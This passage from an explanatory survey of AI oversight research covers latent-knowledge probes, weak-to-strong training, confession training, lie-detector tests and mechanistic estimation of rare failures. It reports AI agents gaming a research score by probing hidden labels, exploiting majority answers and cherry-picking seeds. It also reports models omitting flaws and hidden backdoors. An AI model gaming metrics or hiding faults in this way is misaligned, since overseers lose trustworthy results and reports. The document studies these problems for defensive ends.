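Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model's activations other than truth to be this consistent. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels. When the prompt contained wrong answers to earlier questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall.

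The first and last rows of the table have the same loss, although they give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better in their evaluation, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way to choose without them.

### Many things are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has a more serious ambiguity. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter *k*, a probe can give *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 when the question has it and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. A probe for the letter *k* therefore does as well on this loss as a probe for truth.

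The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to detect whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

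Another version of the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler test, the prompt showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted her wrong answers on companies. Two other unsupervised methods were less affected.

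This is some of the most direct evidence about human simulators. A person's beliefs are mostly consistent, so adding more consistency rules would not rule out a probe that tracks them. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they can't be sure the probes represented Alice's beliefs. In the film review test, for example, a probe might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. But the probes were wrong where Alice was wrong, and an overseer without the answers would not have noticed.

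Burns had suggested elsewhere that a model might have only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many groups, cultures and famous people believe.

Mallen and colleagues also found that CCS recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. The main attraction of a method without labels is that it can train on questions nobody can label, but including such questions here made the method worse.

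### Letting the model label its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, with a stronger test of whether labels fit together. They used a model trained only to predict text to label a whole set of examples as true or false. Their algorithm searches for the labels that maximize *αP* − *I*, where *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true, and *α* sets how much *P* counts relative to *I*.

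The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the total rises and sometimes if the total falls, which helps the search escape a bad start. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. The table gives the resulting accuracy, in per cent.

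| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's label per item) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

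The last row is closest to the case that matters for oversight. The correct answers in the blog task came from the bloggers' own statements of their gender, and five people who attempted the task were right only 60% of the time. A model that imitated people's guesses should have scored about 60%, so the method's higher score shows that it did better than human judgement in this case. TruthfulQA is weaker evidence, because surface features reveal many of the correct answers and the model may have seen the questions before. In the third row, people's votes define the correct answer, so a model that perfectly simulated human judgement would get every question right.

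The method finds whichever idea makes the labels easiest to predict, which may not be the one the developer wants. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than guessing because nothing in the poems or the task description indicated that preference.

### When the obvious pattern is not the truth

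Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests had been too easy. They used harder sets of questions to test a range of methods, including CCS, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and an algorithm similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute.

The researchers first added distractions to maths problems. Each prompt offered a right and a wrong solution and mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions had a smaller effect, and a change of tense had almost none. Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the researchers asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political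 leaning instead.

Lopsided training sets also hurt performance. An overseer looking for malicious commands would probably have examples that were almost all safe. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones, on the same scale as the quirky-model probes. A probe trained only on simple statements about which number is larger scored 0.87, because its training did not include the lopsided set. With a smaller language model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67.

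The third set mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the spread in scores came from the maths. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence on both. Every method that worked without labels for these questions stayed below 60%.

Combining several probes, or mixing easy labels with consistency rules, helped in some tests but not reliably. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong training, and they concede that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic. They worry more that such failures would go undetected in real use, because a developer looking for illegal acts that people wouldn't notice has no correct labels to show that the method was sorting by something else.

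### Weak supervisors and strong students

Some researchers accept that the labels will contain mistakes and ask how much a capable model can learn from them anyway. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

(trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

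The strong ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the strong ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the score is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

This can work if the student already has the relevant concept and the labels mainly indicate which concept to use. As with human raters, scattered mistakes then do little harm, but a capable student may learn mistakes that follow a pattern.

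*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the set-up. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Training that also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

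The OpenAI researchers pointed out that the small models they used as supervisors might make different kinds of mistakes than people do. A model trained on human writing may reproduce human mistakes much more easily than a small network's. So a student that scores well with a small model as supervisor might still become a human simulator if people supplied the labels.

### Handing the research to AI

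The score can be calculated automatically, so it is a convenient target for both AI and human researchers. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem. Each copy started from a different suggestion, and all nine shared a forum. The student was a small open model, and the supervisor was a smaller one.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The Claude agents recovered 0.97 within five more days, using 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though they had used neither to develop it. Their second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding.

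These transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so the test questions had in effect become practice questions, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the project. Part of the chat test also treats people's preferences as the correct answers. A student that predicted those preferences perfectly would score as well there as an honest one, so that part could not reveal a human simulator.

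The gains did not carry over when Anthropic tried one method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its normal training systems. The improvement was half a point, which was not statistically significant. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues it was a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore not have been tested at that scale.

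The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it.
- On coding, agents ran the programs against tests instead of having the student judge them. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right.
- To discover a hidden label, agents changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up.
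- Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating, but correct labels and a well-defined task made this easier. With a vaguer goal, it would be harder to tell a trick that raised the score from progress.

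### Can people check the AI's ideas?

So far, people can understand the agents' methods. One method, which scored 0.93, gives more weight to training examples where CCS and the weak supervisor agree, then adjusts the student until its choice between two replies no longer depends on which comes first. Someone who knows the field can follow each part. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

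Anthropic's researchers don't expect agents' work to stay legible if agents are rewarded only for results. They use the phrase "alien science" for a future in which AI systems produce ideas that people can't verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible. But legibility would not be enough. A person can completely understand a training method and still not know whether it works on questions without known answers, because nobody can calculate its score on them.

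Anthropic later had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. There too, somebody had to define the right behaviour in advance. Jan Leike leads Anthropic's alignment science team and worked on the weak-to-strong project. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he conceded that "we're still doing alignment 'on easy mode'", since the models aren't really superhuman yet.

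### Rewarding confessions

Developers can also train for honesty directly, but ordinary reinforcement learning tends to work against it. Greenblatt told Transformer that it "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work, because it would get penalized". Users of Claude Opus 4.5 have seen the model fail to mention a glaring problem, then identify it immediately when asked.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) describes an attempt to remove the penalty. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, a separate account of how well it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that passed a coding test by cheating would keep whatever reward the cheating earned and gain more by admitting it.

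OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on situations outside the training, including invented facts and reward hacking. When the model misbehaved or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

The method relies on the truth being easier to produce than a convincing cover story. That is plausible for obvious cheating, because the model could describe what it just did in a sentence. But a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected, and the method also needs a judge to decide whether each confession is honest. If the judge misses a kind of misconduct, a model that admits only what the judge would notice gets as much reward as one that admits everything. In the vault example, a human simulator can likewise score as well as an honest reporter, so good results on misconduct that the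 judge can recognise do not rule one out.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona inside the model to reveal latent knowledge, instead of using a separate network to interpret the activations.

### Testing a lie detector

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so testing a lie detector requires examples where the experimenters know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have enough such examples. A model that gives a false answer may be lying, but it may also be mistaken or playing a role.

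Suppose a model gives 100 false answers and believes 40 of them. A perfect lie detector would flag the other 60. An experimenter who counted every false answer as a lie would conclude that the detector had missed 40% of the lies. A falsehood detector that flagged all 100 answers would look perfect on the same test, even though 40 of them were honest mistakes. It would also be useful to an overseer, but it would need knowledge of the subject that the overseer may not be able to check.

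Experimenters can instruct a model to lie, but that model may work quite differently internally from one that deceives for its own reasons. They can also use training to give a model something to hide. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to work it out from the hints it learned to give. Questioning the model and analysing its activations were both effective ways to recover the word.

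In that experiment, the researchers knew that there was a secret and that it was a single word. An overseer checking whether a model is hiding a flaw in its code would not know whether there was a flaw or what kind it was. The quirky models have a similar limit, because their creators decided what the models would know and when they would say otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. Until there is one, researchers can test lie detectors only on planted lies and secrets, just as they test auditing agents on planted faults.

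## What can be calculated from a model's weights without running it?

A lie detector judges one answer at a time, so an overseer who relies on one learns only about questions that somebody has asked. Every test that involves running a model has the same limit. Suppose a rare combination of details in the request makes a model leave a security hole in one login change in a million. A developer who tests a million random login changes has a 63% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and needs about three million for a 95% chance. If customers then request a billion login changes, about a thousand will contain the hole.

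A fault may be more common in use than in testing, because customers may send different kinds of requests. AIcrowd, a machine-learning contest platform, also warns that a capable model is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots" (staged opportunities to misbehave). Running a model on many inputs is therefore unlikely to show reliably whether it would undermine human control in an unusual situation.

A developer also has the model's weights, which determine what it does on every input, including those that nobody has tried. Mechanistic estimation calculates a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of running the network on sampled inputs. Much of this research comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the diamond-in-the-vault problem.

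### Proofs, samples and reasoned estimates

People can often estimate a quantity well without being able to prove much about it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting the primes between e^*N* and e^*N* + 1,000*N*, where *N* is one billion. Roughly one in a billion numbers of this size is prime. The range contains 1,000 billion whole numbers, so it should contain about 1,000 primes. A mathematician can be quite confident that the count is between 500 and 2,000, although a proof might require an impossible amount of computing.

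This estimate comes from a known fact about primes and the assumption that this range is typical, not from sampling. A newly discovered pattern in the primes might change it. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument.

Another of their examples shows how an estimate can be revised as each part of a calculation is done. The task is to add up the sixth digit after the decimal point of each square root from √101 to √120. Before any digit is calculated, a reasonable estimate of the total is 20 × 4.5 = 90, because the digits 0 to 9 average 4.5. A short calculation shows that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049876, so its sixth digit is 5 and the estimate rises to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, so the estimate returns to 90. After all twenty digits are calculated, the estimate equals the exact total, 78.

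Sampling relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble the tested ones, which isn't allowed in a mechanistic estimate. *Competing with sampling*, Alignment Research Center's account of its work in 2025, gives an example. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. The sampled estimate of the average is 1, but the mechanistic estimate is only about 0.0001 (100 divided by a million), because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs with the rest.

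The sampled estimate would almost certainly be closer to the truth in this case. ARC accepts the restriction because it wants a method that has to find the reason for a network's behaviour. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation and that an estimator with this explanation would be right. Training also selects weights that make a model look good to people, so good behaviour on the inputs people check is weaker evidence than it would be for a natural process.

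Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the chance of a rare failure. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18, and a developer would need about that many samples to see one. They could reach the same figure with roughly three million samples by estimating the probability of each condition separately. But they would first need to know that there were three conditions and that they were independent.

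### One neuron by hand

The whole calculation for a single neuron fits in a few lines. Suppose the neuron has weights of 3 and 4, replaces a negative weighted sum with zero, and receives two independent random inputs from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

The sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0. The variances of independent numbers add, so the variance of the sum is 3² + 4² = 25 and its standard deviation is 5. If *z* is a standard normal number, the average of max(0, *z*) is 1/√(2π), about 0.399. The neuron's sum has five times the standard deviation of *z*, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

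Estimating the neuron's average output by sampling would take about 85,000 runs to reach a standard error of 0.01. The average output is 1.99 and the average squared output is 12.5, so the variance is 12.5 − 1.99², or about 8.5, and the standard error after *N* runs is √(8.5/*N*).

The next layer is harder because its inputs are neither normal nor independent. Suppose a second neuron has weights 4 and 3 on the same two inputs, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's, again replacing a negative result with zero. Its true average output is about 0.28. Treating the two outputs as normal and independent gives 1.65, because it ignores that they usually rise and fall together and so mostly cancel. Including their exact covariance, which measures this tendency, lowers the estimate to 0.39. The remaining error arises because the difference between the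 outputs isn't normally distributed. It is exactly zero 45% of the time, when both neurons' weighted sums are negative.

### Passing statistics from layer to layer

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce both kinds of error in much larger networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each neuron receives the outputs of every neuron in the previous layer. The weights in these networks are random, as they are before training. The method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs.

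It keeps track of cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, including patterns that involve three neurons at once. In a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third order upwards is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal. The method, called cumulant propagation, has five steps:

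1. Choose *K*, the highest order of cumulant to track.
2. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other cumulants.
3. Calculate the cumulants of each neuron's weighted sum. This step adds no error of its own, because the new mean is simply the weighted sum of the old means, and similar rules hold for the higher orders.
4. Estimate how the cumulants change when the neurons replace negative sums with zero.
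5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every hidden layer, then apply the last set of weights and report the means.

Step 4 relies on Hermite expansions. A Hermite expansion writes a function as a sum of polynomials, chosen so that stopping after any term gives the best approximation of that degree for normally distributed inputs. For a standard normal *z*, the expansion begins

max(0, *z*) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5*z* + 0.199(*z*² − 1) + …

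When *z* is 2, these three terms add up to about 2.0, which is correct, and when *z* is −1, they add up to about −0.1 instead of 0. If *z* is a standard normal number, every term after the first averages zero, so the first term equals the average found above.

The expansion also gives the covariance of two neurons' outputs as a series that is easy to calculate. For the two neurons in the example, the series is 6 + 1.83 + 0 + 0.14 + …, which approaches the exact value of 8.05. Several terms matter here because the neurons have almost the same weights. In a random network with *n* neurons per layer, the typical correlation between two neurons is about 1/√*n*. With 256 neurons per layer, that is 1/16, and the second term is about 2% of the first, so the calculation can stop early.

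But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, however wide the network is. If the series for the first neuron's variance stopped after one term, it would give 6.25 instead of 8.5. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate the statistics that involve the same neuron more than once. When *K* is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. In a test without these two corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider.

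The amount of computation rises quickly with *K*. A layer of 256 neurons has about 16.8 million third-order cumulants, counting every ordering of three neurons, and about 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. For *K* of three or more, Wu and colleagues store the highest-order cumulants in a compact form, which reduces the running time by a factor of about *n* without changing the answer.

### How the estimates compare with sampling

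Running a network of width *n* once takes on the order of *n*² steps, and sampling needs on the order of 1/*ε*² runs to reduce the typical error to *ε*, so sampling takes time of order *n*²/*ε*². Wu and colleagues prove that the compact version of their method takes time of order *n*/*ε*². For a network 1,000 neurons wide, that would be 1,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors, which could be large.

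The theorem applies to networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. It also requires *ε* to be at most on the order of 1/*n*, so the advantage appears only when a precise answer is needed. The error is averaged over random networks, so the method could do much worse on a particular one.

Experiments on networks of ordinary size are more informative about practical use. Wu and colleagues tested networks that replace negative sums with zero, and averaged the results over five random seeds. To find the correct answers, they ran each network on about 17 billion samples. On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases, they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was about a thousandfold with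 two hidden layers, but with eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations but leave out repeated work that the current software does and better software could avoid. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often took longer to run than sampling. The researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

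Depth is a more fundamental problem. The error of a sampled estimate doesn't grow with the number of layers, but this method's squared error grew roughly as the number of layers to the power *K*. With third-order cumulants (*K* = 3), doubling the depth would make the squared error about eight times as large. The method also does poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

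The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd have since organised a public contest to improve the method, and promised at least $100,000 in prizes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest's networks still have random weights. They are 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, according to jamesrahenry's newsletter post *predicting a network without running*.

### Estimating rare behaviour

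Sampling is least useful for rare events. If an event has probability *p*, the typical error of an estimate from *N* samples is about √(*p*/*N*). When *p* is below 1/*N*, this error is larger than *p*, so guessing zero would be more accurate.

Wu and colleagues tested their mechanistic method on rare events by changing the last activation function to give 1 if the neuron's sum was above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the probability that the sum exceeded 3. They compared the method with sampling that used a similar amount of computing, enough for 5,695 runs. For events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695, or about one in 570,000, the method's typical error was less than 30% of the probability. The method remained better than sampling and three other methods until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

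In an earlier paper, *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied small language models that were already trained. They tried two ways to estimate the probability that a model would produce a particular rare output, given inputs from a precisely defined distribution.

One method was importance sampling, which involves searching for inputs that make the rare output more likely, testing many of them, and correcting for how often they would normally occur. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the requests that contain a certain word and on no others, and the word appears in one request in 100,000. A tester who tries 10,000 requests with the word will see about 100 failures. Multiplying 1% by one in 100,000 gives an overall probability of one in ten million. If a different word also triggered the behaviour and the search missed it,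 the estimate would be too low.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and calculates how often they would produce the rare output. Suppose the score for an ordinary answer exceeds the score for the harmful one by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the differences are normally distributed, the harmful answer will score higher about three times in ten million. This approach doesn't need an example of the harmful answer, but it is sensitive to the shape of the distribution. If the true standard deviation were 2.2, the probability would be almost ten times higher.

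Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both were better than ordinary sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes how the team then moved to simpler random networks to develop the theory. The results for random networks therefore have stronger guarantees but are further from practical use than those for language models.

Developers could also use a good estimate of a rare risk to train a model. A dangerous event may be so rare that it never occurs in ordinary training, so the model doesn't learn to avoid it. If developers could calculate the event's probability from the weights, they could adjust the weights to reduce it without seeing an example. Wu and colleagues tested this idea on a harmless task, using their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less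 efficiently than ordinary training.

### Networks that have learned something

Training creates structure that this method ignores. In a wide random network, the activations are close to normally distributed, and the low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, but there are too many high-order cumulants to track them all. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an estimator will need some form of "advice" about which ones matter, updated at each step of training. It compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step from one stage of training to the next to be much harder.

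Work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on very small trained networks supports that expectation. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family that reads a list of numbers and reports the position of the second largest. The table shows how far ARC got in estimating the accuracy of three networks in this family from their weights.

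| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that matches sampling |

With two inputs, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the network only has to find the smaller one. It compares two scores whose difference is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where the multipliers *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the multipliers always lead to the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when the inputs are almost the same. That happens in about one case in 2π × 2,048, or 13,000. Calculating this rate takes a handful of operations, while estimating it by running the network would take tens of thousands of samples.

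ARC's researchers also understand parts of the 432-weight network. One of its sixteen neurons approximately stores the largest number seen up to the previous step, and others calculate the largest number with one left out. The researchers used this idea to build by hand a larger network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the remaining neurons in the trained network are too densely connected to analyse this way, and the errors from each approximation grow as the analysis continues. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough if an estimate matched sampling on this network.

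An overseer could know what several neurons do and still be unable to calculate how often the network fails, so a plausible explanation of part of a model may give the overseer little information about its rare mistakes.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on another kind of trained network, which has one very wide hidden layer and in which only the last set of weights is trained, but it had not fully solved the problem. Nobody has a comparable method for models in everyday use. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems of a simple type, but can't predict the figure by analysing how the model works.

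Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes the inputs are random numbers from a known distribution, but no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, points out that nobody can deduce from first principles how often people want help with homework. The proposed solution is to sample the inputs to learn about them, but still analyze the model mechanistically. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, a researcher can estimate the mean from examples and calculate the rest. ARC has spent very little time on more realistic cases.

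### What should count as a good estimate?

An overseer can check a proof step by step, but there is no agreed procedure for checking a reasoned guess. Christiano and colleagues imagine an algorithm called a heuristic estimator that would do for estimates what a proof checker does for proofs. People or programs would give it a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about that quantity, and it would combine the arguments into a best guess of the quantity's value. If one argument proved that the quantity was between 3 and 5, the estimate would have to fall in that range.

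Their main proposal is that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of a quantity *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set of arguments taken from Π. The first requirement is

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′).

The best guess about what a fuller analysis will conclude should equal the current estimate. In the square-root example, the estimate before any calculation is 90. Working out the digit for √101 could raise or lower it, but the average of the possible new estimates is 85.5 + 4.5 = 90. Anyone who expects the new estimate to be higher should already have raised the current one.

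A second requirement is that the estimator's errors not be predictable from its estimates of other quantities. If one estimate tended to be too low whenever another was high, raising the first in those cases would make it more accurate on average.

Christiano and colleagues don't have a general algorithm that meets these requirements. An estimator could satisfy the first one trivially by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case, so they also considered a version that requires errors to average out over a known set of problems. But they showed that a natural form of this requirement is computationally intractable, under standard assumptions, for the basic problem of estimating the average product of related normal variables.

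ARC has since adopted a more practical standard, which it calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for any type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing, provided it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice can't simply contain the answer, because the method has to work on many randomly chosen questions about the network. In one version, a second program monitors the training and writes the advice as it goes. This takes about as long as the training itself, so it would roughly double the computing needed to train a model.

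Even if this worked, the Alignment Research Center expects that the advice might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An overseer would have to rely on proofs about the estimating algorithm and on tests of its results, much as people trust a calculator without following each operation. This could still help, because researchers can study one algorithm carefully and then use it on many models.

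Christiano thinks that explanations of this kind very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The results on small trained networks give little reason for a higher estimate.

### Noticing an unusual reason

ARC hopes that explanations of a network's behaviour could also help detect when a familiar output is produced in an unfamiliar way. In the vault example from its work on eliciting latent knowledge, the predicted video looks the same whether the diamond is there or a robber has faked the camera feed, but the predictor computes it differently in each case. If developers had an explanation of why the predicted video shows a diamond in thousands of ordinary cases, they could flag any case it didn't cover, even if they couldn't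 tell what had happened.

This idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, would not need correct labels for cases that people can't judge. The detector that Mallen and colleagues built for their quirky models does something similar by flagging statistically unusual activations. But an activation can be unusual for harmless reasons, such as a question on a new subject, whereas ARC wants to know whether the reason for the output has changed.

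The idea is still far from practical. *A Mike's-Eye View*, an account of ARC's research, acknowledges that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. A definition would have to settle, for instance, whether a model that recognises a diamond from its reflection does so for the same reason as one that sees it directly. ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it works on explaining ordinary behaviour.

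### Learning to read weights

Other researchers look for patterns in weights without trying to explain how the weights produce a network's behaviour. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues trained a predictor on a large collection of small image classifiers whose accuracy they already knew. It could then predict a new network's accuracy from simple statistics of the weights, such as their averages and spread, without running the network. This can help rank similar networks. But the predictor is least reliable for networks unlike those it was trained on, and an overall accuracy score does not reveal a rare fault.

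General-purpose language models can also try to read weights if someone gives them the numbers as text. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked at a small network's weights and named the game the network had learned to play. Astra also raised a small language model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could when it was also allowed to inspect their attention patterns, which show how a model relates different parts of a text.

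Ahmed tested whether such answers come from following the calculation or from guessing from familiar examples. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as plain text, but no tools or category names. Claude did some accurate arithmetic. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates.

Claude was much less reliable about what the networks did. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a set of images of vehicles and animals. Claude named the dataset and found that the outputs formed two groups, which matched vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs without changing how the network worked. Claude found the two groups again but named the outputs by the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it described the outputs for cars, ships and trucks as four-legged animals. It interpreted nine pairs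 of categories and got all of them wrong.

Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude was 70% confident that the network recognised photographs of animals, and interpreted its output for trees as "frog", partly because that output responded to green. For a barely trained version of the same network, Claude correctly guessed some kind of scenery, but was only 30% confident.

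These results come from one model, mostly with a single run of each test, and nobody could easily follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. Ahmed did not test GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't refute the report on it. They show that a correct description is weak evidence that a model has understood the weights, especially if the network is a familiar kind. An overseer could apply Ahmed's test by renumbering the outputs and checking whether the description changes to match.

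Special training and tools may help models read weights. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, language models trained to do this with code that does part of the calculation. Their developers report up to 99% accuracy at simulating small networks. Other researchers train models to describe weight changes in words. In both cases, the overseer depends on another model's reading and needs some way to check it.

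### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Having all the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can find out what they do. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant certain behaviours that no efficient inspection will detect. A search of the weights could find such a behaviour in principle, but it would take far too long to be practical.

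According to the ARC researcher, most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer who reads the code learns only what the program outputs for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, standard mechanistic analysis could fail completely in the worst case.

These results concern people who deliberately hide something, and they don't show that ordinary training produces weights that are equally hard to analyse. They do rule out a general method that takes any finished network and efficiently finds every dangerous behaviour. ARC proposes to get around this by watching training and recording new structure as it forms. Developers who train their own models could do that, but a company that downloads finished weights from a stranger would have no such record.

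## Can one model read another's internal state and report on it?

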